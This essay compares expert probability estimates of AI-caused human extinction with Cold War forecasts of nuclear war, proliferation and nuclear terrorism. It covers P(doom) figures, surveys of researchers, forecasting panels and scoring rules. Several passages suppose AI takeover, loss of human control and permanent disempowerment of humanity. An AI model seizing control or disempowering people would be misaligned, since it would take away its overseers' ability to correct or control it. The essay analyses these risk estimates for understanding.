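# Judging extreme expert probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes: nuclear war and AI extinction

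## What probabilities do experts give for AI catastrophe?

An unprecedented catastrophe is a disaster of a kind that has never happened, such as an all-out nuclear war between great powers or human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Experts still assign probabilities to such events, some of them very close to 0 or 1. Confident predictions of nuclear war were common during the Cold War. Today, some researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI above 95%, while others put it below one in ten thousand. They have access to much the same evidence, and there are no past human extinctions to check their estimates against.

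A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, stated as a probability. Two well-informed people can hold different credences about the same event. An extreme probability is a credence below roughly 1% or above roughly 90%. AI researchers informally use P(doom) for a person's credence that AI will cause a disaster of the worst kind. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

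### Individual estimates

These estimates became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed and gave a probability.

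The quotations from Hubinger and six other people come from sources close to first hand. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Hubinger's post. Roman Yampolskiy spoke at length in a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a number to a New York Times reporter, whose profile DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. Dario Amodei's phrase appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scribner quoted Geoffrey Hinton from CNN and Yann LeCun from X. Forbes Australia reported Paul Christiano's remark at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026.

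| Person | Figure | Event and wording | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99%, as others report it | No "good outcome long-term for humanity" | None of his own; the interviewer proposed 100 years | Someone creates general superintelligence |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter he was talking to | None | None with the figure; his book's title supplies one, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
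| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | P(doom), which he calls "a wild guess" | None | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | "AI could kill all humans" | "within the next decade" | None |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | None; "a high risk" | "an AI takeover" | "within the next three years" | None |
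| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | None; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | P(doom) | None | None |

The highest figure is attributed to Yampolskiy, but its attribution is also the least certain. Lex Fridman, who was interviewing him, introduced him as putting the probability of catastrophe at 99.99% "and many more nines". When Fridman asked for the chance that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people in every domain) would destroy civilization within a hundred years, Yampolskiy gave an argument rather than a number, comparing permanent control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine. Business Insider reported this as Yampolskiy's own estimate of a 99.9% chance of human extinction within the next hundred years. But the bad outcomes he discussed with Fridman include futures in which people survive in safety but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo".

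In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Yampolskiy recommended not building superintelligence at all and thought the United States and China could agree not to. His near-certainty of disaster therefore concerns what happens if somebody builds it. To forecast what will actually happen, one has to multiply his probability by the chance that somebody does. A person who shares Yampolskiy's 99.99% but thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence this century should put the chance of disaster by that route at about 60%. Much confusion about P(doom) arises when one person gives a conditional probability and another quotes it as a forecast.

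Three figures circulate for Yudkowsky's estimate. He told the reporter 99.5%. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, cites a 2022 essay for a probability of about 1 that artificial general intelligence ends up "killing literally everyone". Popular lists give "above 95%". All three mean "almost certainly" and look close as percentages, but they are further apart as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. 95% is 19 to 1, and 99.5% is 199 to 1. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, gave a more specific estimate in 2021, a 77% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced, planning, strategic AI. He was commenting on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose own estimate for the same event and year AI Impacts lists as over 10%. This is one of the few public disagreements in which two people clearly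 answered the same question, and their odds differ by a factor of up to 30.

Amodei's range shows how a forecast can change meaning when others repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines P(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction and lists Amodei's as 10–25%. But Amodei gave that range for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, which could still leave billions of people alive. Extinction is only one such outcome, so his probability of extinction cannot be higher than that range and could be far lower. The same is true of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2023 gave a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

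With Hubinger it was the date that moved. Shendruk quotes his post correctly, "within the next decade", and a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. The likeliest cause is Coxon's post, which did speak of the end of the decade. The slip matters more than it may seem to. Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would amount to only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and conversely a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% over the full ten years. (Hubinger probably does not think the risk is the same every year. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself. That would put most of the danger late in the period and make the misquotation worse.)

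Among sceptics, too, the listed numbers can be more precise than the person's own words. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01% and the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. The campaign group PauseAI, in its *List of p(doom) values*, glosses LeCun's entry as "less likely than an asteroid". On X, LeCun himself compared the risk with nuclear holocaust, and added that any guess is a wild one. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of nuclear holocaust this century could call AI doom "a lot less likely" and mean 1%, which is at least a hundred times the figure in the list. LeCun plainly regards the risk as small, but his post is too vague to support a specific probability.

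Christiano, by contrast, gave a clear event and a clear deadline but no number. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Two months later he spoke of "a high risk" within three years. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, but that figure predates both statements and specifies neither an event nor a date, so it would be wrong to apply it to them. People use "high risk" for a 10% chance of a plane crash and for a 70% chance of losing a bet, so the phrase barely narrows down the probability.

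Other researchers who have worked at the leading laboratories gave figures in the same weeks. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the probability of extinction at about 50% with no time limit, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years. Williams's estimate applies only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, so someone who expects a slowdown could accept it and still give a low overall forecast.

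Globaia's *How It Could Go* is a rare attempt to sort public estimates by the outcome they refer to. It identifies at least four questions that people were answering: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. It omits estimates that could not be traced to the person's own words, so several prominent people have no number on its chart. Part of the spread between 99.99% and 0.01% therefore comes from people answering different questions, but much of it is real disagreement. For example, Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die if superintelligence arrives, and LeCun would disagree under any definition.

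### Surveys

Individual estimates reach the public because the person is famous or the number is alarming, so they are a poor guide to what a typical expert believes. The best-known attempt to measure typical opinion is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey. Different respondents received different versions of the extinction question. The most general version, which 1,321 people answered, asked how likely it is that future advances in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way.

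*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the surveyed researchers' median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. The range also implies that at least one respondent in twenty, some 66 people, answered zero, and that about as many answered 70% or more. Both extremes therefore have support among ordinary researchers as well as public figures. Newspapers usually report this survey as "AI researchers say 5%", which is accurate for the median respondent but omits that the field has no common view.

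The wording of the question made fairly little difference to the answers. According to AI Impacts, the median was 5% or more in all four versions, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The lack of a date in the question is a more serious weakness, because some respondents may have been thinking of the next thirty years and others of the next thousand.

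The people who answered may also differ from those who did not. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of the researchers contacted had responded, and that those who find the subject unconvincing may never have opened the survey. Their absence would push the published figures up. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may avoid a career in building it, which would push the figures down. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

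*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, covers the survey that Grace's team ran in December 2024. Globaia reports the survey's median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment as 10%, double the 2023 figure. The question still didn't specify a time frame. The median may have doubled because AI advanced quickly between the surveys and gave respondents new evidence, or because different people replied. Such a large change in one year also suggests that people hold these estimates loosely and have little basis for them.

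Self-selection can raise a figure by much more than a factor of two. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the audience filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. The survey used the general question from the 2023 survey, but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median. Some of the difference is due to the added assumption, and some to the two years of AI progress between the surveys. But people who choose to attend a talk on why AI will kill everyone do not represent the public, still less AI researchers, and Kestin and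 Soares list this first among their study's limitations.

After an hour the median had risen to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to support a conclusion. The audience also became more confident in its answers, especially the newcomers. Nothing in that hour had tested their judgment. They had listened to a leading advocate make the case and a moderator raise objections. A good case can move people toward the truth, but the change shows how much a group's estimate can depend on who is in the room and what they have just heard. The lowest option on the answer sheet was "under 5%", so the results don't distinguish an estimate of 4% from one in a million.

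Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 AI language models in November 2026. Their answers were much closer together than the researchers', with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. In their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect published human estimates and choices the developers made in training. To the extent that answers repeat earlier estimates, their agreement adds no evidence, whether they come from models or from people who have read the same essays.

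The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids the two worst faults of these surveys by specifying both the event and the date. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents gave one forecast with no assumption about AI progress and others for particular scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers these two scenarios. The median expert's answers were as follows.

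| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasters put the risk under rapid progress at five times the risk under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and at more than twelve times for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective measures first.

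Two forecasters can thus agree about every scenario and still differ in the total. Suppose someone accepts the 10% and 2% for the end of the century and sees a one-in-four chance of rapid progress, with slow progress otherwise. The overall probability is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Someone who is three-quarters sure of rapid progress gets 8% from the same two numbers. (The medians in the table need not fit together in this way, because the median expert for one question may be a different person from the median expert for another, and because progress could also fall between slow and rapid.)

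The LEAP median for 2100 and the researchers' median in 2023 are both 5%, but this is a coincidence, because the two questions covered different outcomes. LEAP's definition of a global catastrophe includes events that leave up to nine-tenths of humanity alive, so any fast extinction would count as one, but most such catastrophes would not be extinctions. The researchers' question included permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody. When LEAP asked its panel in mid-2026 about a defined event by set dates, the median expert gave probabilities far below 95% and, for any date after 2030, far above one in ten thousand. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, have tended to give lower probabilities of extinction than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament, their median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the experts.

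### How to read and grade such a number

Forecasters usually start with how often an event has occurred in a reference class, a set of past cases they consider comparable. For example, they can estimate the chance of dying in a plane crash from a century of flights. For AI extinction, the choice of class largely determines the estimate. Shendruk, who calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", compares it with religious predictions of the end of the world, all of which have failed, giving a frequency of zero. Yampolskiy compares humanity's position with that of squirrels trying to control humans, and the record of contests between such unequal species gives a frequency near one. Neither class fits well. Nobody would have survived to count a prophecy of the end that came true, and humans design AI systems and decide when to turn them on, while squirrels had no such control over humans.

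When the starting frequency is so disputable, it helps to know how good the forecaster is. The standard test is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, nine in ten of the events they call 90% likely happen. If only seven in ten do, the forecaster is overconfident, meaning their probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the results justify. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. A single event that was given a 90% chance and didn't happen doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because one in ten such events should fail to happen.

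A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 99% probability and it does not happen. The Brier penalty is 0.99², or 0.98. The logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, because the forecaster gave a 1% probability to what occurred. A 50% forecast receives penalties of 0.25 and 0.69 whether or not the event happens. Had the event happened, the 99% forecast would have received almost no penalty under either rule. Choosing 99% over 50% therefore risks a large loss for a modest gain. Over many questions, someone who always says 99%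 scores better than someone who always says 50% only if the events happen more than about 75% of the time under the Brier score, or more than about 85% under the logarithmic score.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most when a forecast near 0% or 100% turns out to be wrong. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, so it is almost the same for a mistaken 99% (0.98) as for a mistaken 99.99% (0.9998). The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. It doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 between those two forecasts and is infinite for a mistaken 100%. Anyone who answered 0% in the 2023 survey would also receive an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event happened.

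Both rules are useful because they reward candour. A forecaster whose real credence is q and who states p can expect a Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The logarithmic rule has the same property.

Forecasts of AI extinction can't be scored yet, because there is no outcome to score them against. Yudkowsky's 99.5% has no deadline, so no number of years without extinction would refute it, and Yampolskiy's claim can't be tested unless someone builds a superintelligence. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Hubinger's estimate does have a deadline, but if people are still alive in September 2036, a forecast of 10% will earn a Brier penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 0.01% a penalty of almost zero. Both are excellent scores, so that result would barely distinguish the two forecasts, even though one put the danger a thousand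 times higher.

Such forecasts are further apart than their percentages suggest. Going from 1% to 0.01% is a change of less than one percentage point, as is going from 99% to 99.99%, but each changes the odds by a factor of 101. The first lowers the odds of extinction from 1:99 to 1:9,999, and the second raises them from 99:1 to 9,999:1. The factor is the same because a 99.99% chance of extinction is a 0.01% chance of survival.

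Odds are also the natural scale for evidence because, by Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an event by how many times likelier that evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Someone at even odds needs evidence worth a factor of 99 to reach 99%, and a further factor of 101 to reach 99.99%. The second step is invisible on most charts, but it takes slightly stronger evidence than the first. A sceptic going from 1% down to 0.01% also needs evidence worth a factor of 101, against the event.

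## What did Cold War experts predict about nuclear war?

Nobody can score forecasts of AI extinction yet, but many Cold War predictions about nuclear weapons are now past their deadlines. In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) collects many such predictions, quoting politicians, scientists and strategists who expected nuclear war, a rapid spread of nuclear weapons or, later, nuclear terrorism. He wrote the book to calm these fears, which he considers excessive, so he had a reason to choose forecasts that failed.

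A prediction can be clearly proven wrong only if it has a deadline and no conditions. If someone predicts war "unless" governments change course, people can argue afterwards about whether governments did. A prediction with no date can always still come true, so it works only as a warning. The table lists some of the best-known statements.

| Speaker | Predicted event | Deadline | Condition | Confidence |
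|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement Attlee, 1945 | Loss of civilisation | None | No "bold course" | Implied certainty |
| Joseph Grew, 1945 | War with the Soviet Union | None | None | "as certain as anything in this world" |
| H. G. Wells, 1945 | "the end of everything we call life" | "close at hand" | None | "cannot be evaded" |
| Bertrand Russell, 1951 | Extinction, barbarism or world government | End of the century | Nothing "quite unforeseeable" happens | Implied near-certainty |
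| C. P. Snow, 1960 | A nuclear bomb goes off | Ten years | The arms race continues and accelerates | "certainty" |
| Herman Kahn, 1960 | "a cataclysm" | 2000, "maybe" 1965 | No "more serious and sober thought" | "firm belief" |
| John McCone, early 1960s | Nuclear war | None | China gets the bomb and the Western alliance is not much stronger | "almost inevitable" |
| Hans Morgenthau, 1979 | "a strategic nuclear war" | None | None | "ineluctably" |
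| Jimmy Carter, 1981 | Use of nuclear weapons | None | None | "may be only a matter of time" |
| Helen Caldicott, 1984 | Nuclear war | None | Ronald Reagan wins re-election | "a mathematical certainty" |

Only Russell's statement has a firm date and makes no demands on anyone's policy, and even he added a hedge.

### Predictions of war

When Attlee became British prime minister in July 1945, he knew "absolutely nothing" about the consequences of dropping an atomic bomb, as he later told his former press secretary. On 28 August, three weeks after Hiroshima, he wrote a memorandum on the subject, which was the first paper to go before a new cabinet committee on atomic energy, according to *The Nuclear Certificate*, the introduction to a collection of British cabinet documents. Attlee concluded that "only a bold course can save civilisation", words the National Archives used as the title of its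 piece. A month after writing it, he told President Harry Truman that the great powers faced decisions vital "to the very survival of civilisation".

Attlee said that only a bold course could save civilisation, and he wanted the great powers to give up war and their territorial ambitions. They gave up neither, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Civilisation survived anyway, so Attlee's claim, taken literally, was wrong. But he gave no date, so he could always have answered that the disaster was still to come.

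His military advisers were more specific. In December 1945 the Chiefs of Staff Committee heard that Britain and Canada together could be making 60 bombs a year by 1950. Britain did not test its first bomb until October 1952. In July 1946 a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard estimated that between 30 and 120 Soviet bombs, accurately delivered, would make the United Kingdom collapse without an invasion. No such attack has happened, so the estimate is untested and we can learn little from it, despite its precision.

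One very confident forecast from 1945 did come true. In February, Sir Edward Appleton, who ran the British government's scientific research department, told King George VI's private secretary that a couple of the unfinished bombs dropped on Japan "would end the war overnight", with "no doubt about that". Japan surrendered within a week of the second bomb. Mueller argues that the Soviet declaration of war, made between the two bombings, may have been enough by itself. Even so, Appleton correctly predicted that the bombings would be followed by surrender, five months before the first atomic explosion, and a collection of failed alarms would leave his forecast out.

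Most of the early predictions of a third world war were simple extrapolations. Twenty years had separated the first two world wars, so many people expected the next one around 1965. That forecast relied on a single interval between wars, which is very little to extrapolate from. In 1950 the historian Arnold Toynbee extrapolated more broadly, writing that Western wars had been growing in intensity and that the war of 1939–45 was not the climax.

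Grew, an experienced American diplomat, gave no date for the war he predicted with the Soviet Union, but his prediction is one of the few open-ended ones that have definitely failed, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991. Wells, the novelist and futurist, had been too hopeful in 1914, when he called the First World War "the war that will end war". In 1945 he expected the end of all life. Albert Einstein thought war inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed. Mueller remarks that Einstein and other atomic scientists stated such conclusions with a certainty they would never have expressed about physics.

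The philosopher Bertrand Russell came closest to making a prediction that could be proved wrong. Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, reproduces his list of three possibilities, one of which would come about by the end of the century "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs": human life would have ended, the population would have fallen catastrophically and the survivors reverted to barbarism, or a single government would hold all the major weapons of war. By 2000 none of the three had happened. Instead there had been a long standoff in which each side could destroy the other and neither attacked. Russell's hedge doesn't excuse the error, because the standoff was foreseeable and some people foresaw it. The strategist Bernard Brodie had argued as early as 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces should now be to avert wars, by guaranteeing retaliation, and by 1955 Winston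 Churchill was predicting that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror".

It is also unclear how pessimistic Russell was, because world government was one of his three outcomes. He could have been 95% sure that one of the three would happen and still have thought catastrophe unlikely. In 1982 the writer Jonathan Schell described a similar choice, between sinking into "the final coma" and ridding the earth of nuclear weapons. He found it hard to believe that the choice would not come soon. Instead, the two sides kept their weapons and, after the Cold War, reduced them from about 70,000 deployed warheads to about 30,000 by 2002. Both men left out the possibility that governments would avoid catastrophe without removing the danger.

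Snow, a novelist and trained scientist, is the best-known example of someone who was certain and wrong, and people often misquote him. In 1960 he said a nuclear bomb would go off "within, at the most, ten years" if the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union continued and accelerated. A single accident would have proved him right, because he did not predict a world war. Mueller gives the arms-race condition in his fifth chapter but omits it from his preface and from the 2018 article, which makes Snow's forecast look unconditional.

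Snow was wrong, since on any natural reading the arms race continued, and by the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had gone off except in tests. His defenders could say that the arms race had not continued, because the two countries signed arms control agreements after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But Mueller replies that these agreements did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity "in the slightest", and each side went on to build more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. If Snow meant 100% by "certainty", his penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule is infinite.

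Predictions by Kahn, a nuclear strategist, are harder to grade. He thought it "most unlikely" that people could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades, and he believed there would be a cataclysm before 2000 unless people thought more seriously about strategy. Strategists, including Kahn, then studied the subject for decades. Whether their thinking was serious and sober enough to meet his condition is a matter of opinion, so nobody can say whether he was wrong.

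McCone's prediction, like Snow's, reached a wider public without its condition. McCone was director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the years before China's first nuclear test. Mueller writes in his preface that McCone predicted a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable". In the book's seventh chapter, Mueller draws on the historian Francis Gavin and reports that McCone said this would follow unless a much stronger Western alliance met the threat. In *Blasts from the Past*, Gavin argues that China looked far more terrifying in 1964 than Saddam Hussein's Iraq did later. China had fought the United States in Korea and attacked India, and Mao Zedong had talked calmly about a war that would kill half of mankind.

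China tested its bomb in October 1964 and became "less aggressive and more mature", in Gavin's words as quoted by H-Diplo/ISSF. At least one official had expected this. Robert Johnson of the State Department argued in internal reports that China wanted the bomb to deter attacks on its territory and that its military policy was cautious, whatever its leaders said. He thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless it came under serious attack. That forecast is close to an extremely low probability, and it has been right so far. Johnson's reasons also appear to have been better than McCone's, because he gave more weight to China's actions than to Mao's statements.

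Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, made perhaps the bleakest statement when he said of the coming nuclear war, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Mueller takes the quotation from another scholar's book, published in 1985, after Morgenthau's death. The prediction is unconditional, but it gives no date, so it can't be proved wrong. President Carter was more careful in his farewell address of January 1981, warning that "it may be only a matter of time" before somebody used nuclear weapons. His warning can't be proved wrong either, because he said "may" and gave no date.

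Caldicott, a physician and antinuclear campaigner, reportedly called nuclear war "a mathematical certainty" if Reagan won a second term. Reagan won, and there had been no nuclear war by the time he left office in January 1989. If she meant that war would happen during that term, which is the natural reading, her prediction failed as clearly as Snow's.

A less famous forecast is easier to test than these. In a 1974 book by the journalist John McPhee, a scientist said that people would have to live with a nuclear explosion killing "a lot of people" every four or five years. At that rate, there should have been ten or more such explosions by now, but there have been none. If they happened at random, once every five years on average, the chance of 52 years without one would be e^(−52/5), or about one in 33,000. Either the scientist got the rate badly wrong, or the forecast assumed that bomb-making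 material would be much easier to get than it turned out to be.

### Predictions of proliferation

Forecasts of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, are better test cases because they usually contained a number and a year. *The Future That Never Came*, in The Wilson Quarterly, says a large increase in the number of nuclear-armed countries "seemed a foregone conclusion". During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said there might be "ten, fifteen, twenty" countries with a nuclear capacity by 1964. In 1963, as president, he gave later dates.

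| Forecast | Nuclear-armed states predicted | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 | 1964 | 5 |
| US intelligence, about 1958 | 16 | 1968 | 5, or 6 with Israel |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 10 | 1970 | 5, or 6 with Israel |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 or 20 | 1975 | 6, or 7 with India |

Israel and India are uncertain in the table because Israel acquired its weapons secretly in the late 1960s, and India tested a device in 1974 but built an arsenal only later. However these two are counted, the forecasts were too high by a factor of about two or three. History News Network puts the number of nuclear states in 2020 at nine, and the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* gives the same total, the United States and eight states that followed it. South Africa also built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

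Kennedy hedged his warning with "may", and in 1963 he added "unless we are successful". The treaty that commits most countries to do without nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, and its supporters can say that his warning helped bring it about. Mueller gives the treaty less credit. He thinks most governments decided they did not want nuclear weapons after considering the cost and how their neighbours were likely to react.

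The forecasters judged quite well which countries could build a bomb, but they wrongly assumed that those countries would build one. In December 1945 the British Chiefs of Staff counted 17 nations with the potential, and in 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, named twelve countries that could soon start a successful programme. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had resisted the temptation to build a bomb once it was physically able to. But Canada, which had worked with the United States and Britain on the wartime bomb project, had already resisted, and Mueller found no sign that its government ever seriously considered building its own bomb.

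The Defense Department made the same mistake in 1963, when it gave Kennedy a list of 20 potential nuclear powers that included Norway, Switzerland, Belgium and Australia. Of the 20, only China, India and Israel have built the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea have also built it, but evidently were not on the list. Kahn made a similar mistake about Japan in 1970, when he expected it to be clearly on the way to nuclear weapons by 1980.

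In 1967 Mueller himself suggested that the spread of nuclear weapons "may have already approached a finite solution", meaning that it might be nearly over. There were five declared nuclear powers at the time, and the total has since almost doubled. His forecast was still much closer than those of Kennedy or the intelligence agencies.

### Predictions of nuclear terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, attention shifted to nuclear terrorism. Graham Allison of Harvard had already written in 1995 that there was "every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade, unless there was "a determined program of action". In 2004 he judged that, on "the current path", a nuclear attack on America in the following ten years was "more likely than not". Both periods ended without a nuclear attack. Mueller complains that nobody can say exactly what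 the current path was or whether governments left it, so Allison can still claim that his warnings worked.

The physicist Richard Garwin made a prediction that is easier to check. In 2007 he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, through terrorism or otherwise, at 20% per year. The chance of ten such years passing without an explosion is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so his estimate implies an 89% chance of at least one by 2017. (Mueller's book gives 87%.) No such explosion occurred. Someone who starts from a yearly figure may not notice how high the probability becomes over a decade.

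In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress, with Allison as one of its nine members, thought it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted urgently. That forecast was broad enough to come true without anything most people would call mass destruction. It covered chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, and American law defined the term so broadly that prosecutors used it to convict a man who had tried to buy hand grenades for an attack on a shopping mall.

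The historian Walter Laqueur wrote in 1996 that some terrorist groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. Mueller counted this as a failed prediction because, by the time he wrote, the future that was foreseeable in 1996 had already passed. But in 2015 Islamic State fighters used mustard gas in Syria. Because Laqueur gave no date, his forecast looked wrong in 2010 but looks at least partly right today.

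Mueller offered an extreme probability of his own. He listed 20 hurdles that terrorists would have to clear to build and explode a bomb, from finding poorly guarded uranium to smuggling the finished weapon into the target country. If they had an even chance at each, they would clear all 20 about once in a million attempts (0.5 to the power of 20). If they had a one-in-three chance at each, the odds would fall to one in 3.5 billion. With an even chance at each hurdle, a hundred separate attempts would have about one chance in 10,000 of producing a success.

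These results depend heavily on how one divides up the task. Michael Levi, who has also written a book on nuclear terrorism, considered ten hurdles with an 80% chance at each, which gives the terrorists about an 11% chance of success. Multiplying the chances is also correct only if clearing one hurdle doesn't change the chance of clearing the next. A group skilled and disciplined enough to get past the first ten would probably do better than average at the rest. Mueller admits that his hurdles may not be fully independent, but answers that even raising the lower figure a thousandfold would leave the odds at one in 3.5 million. The absence of an attack so far is consistent with both his estimate and Levi's, so we can't use it to tell which is closer.

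### Experts who underestimated the bomb

Some eminent people were just as wrong in the other direction. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. Rutherford probably knew more about the nucleus than anyone alive, and he was right that the methods of 1933 used more energy than they released. But he did not foresee the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, and physicists had not yet discovered that a uranium atom could be split.

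Truman later recalled that Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer during the Second World War, had told him, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. American planners who did expect it to work anticipated about 20,000 deaths each in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Wilson Quarterly, more than 100,000 people died in Hiroshima alone. After the bombings, Major Alexander de Seversky, who had inspected both cities for the US secretary of war, told the public that a ten-ton conventional bomb would do at least as much damage to New York or Chicago as an atomic one. He underestimated the atomic bomb's explosive power by a factor of about a thousand.

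Middling estimates are rarer in the record. The best known is Kennedy's: according to his aide Theodore Sorensen, he said after the Cuban missile crisis that the chance the Soviet Union would have gone to war was between one in three and even. Later evidence points to a lower figure. Mueller cites a report that Soviet leaders had secretly decided not to go to war even if the United States invaded Cuba; a historian of the crisis considered its source reliable. He also quotes two analysts who studied the transcripts of Kennedy's meetings and judged the odds that the Americans would have started a war "next to zero". Kennedy knew his own intentions but could only guess at Soviet ones, so a wide range was reasonable. Neither his estimate nor the analysts' can be checked against a frequency, since the crisis happened only once.

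### Whom the record leaves out

These quotations don't show that nearly all Cold War experts expected nuclear war, or that they were bad forecasters. Suppose a thousand experts wrote about nuclear war between 1945 and 1989, and 3% of them called it certain. A diligent collector could find thirty alarming statements, more than enough for a chapter, and the chapter would look the same if the share had been 60%. To find out how often confident experts were wrong, one would need to know how many made confident predictions of any kind, including predictions of peace.

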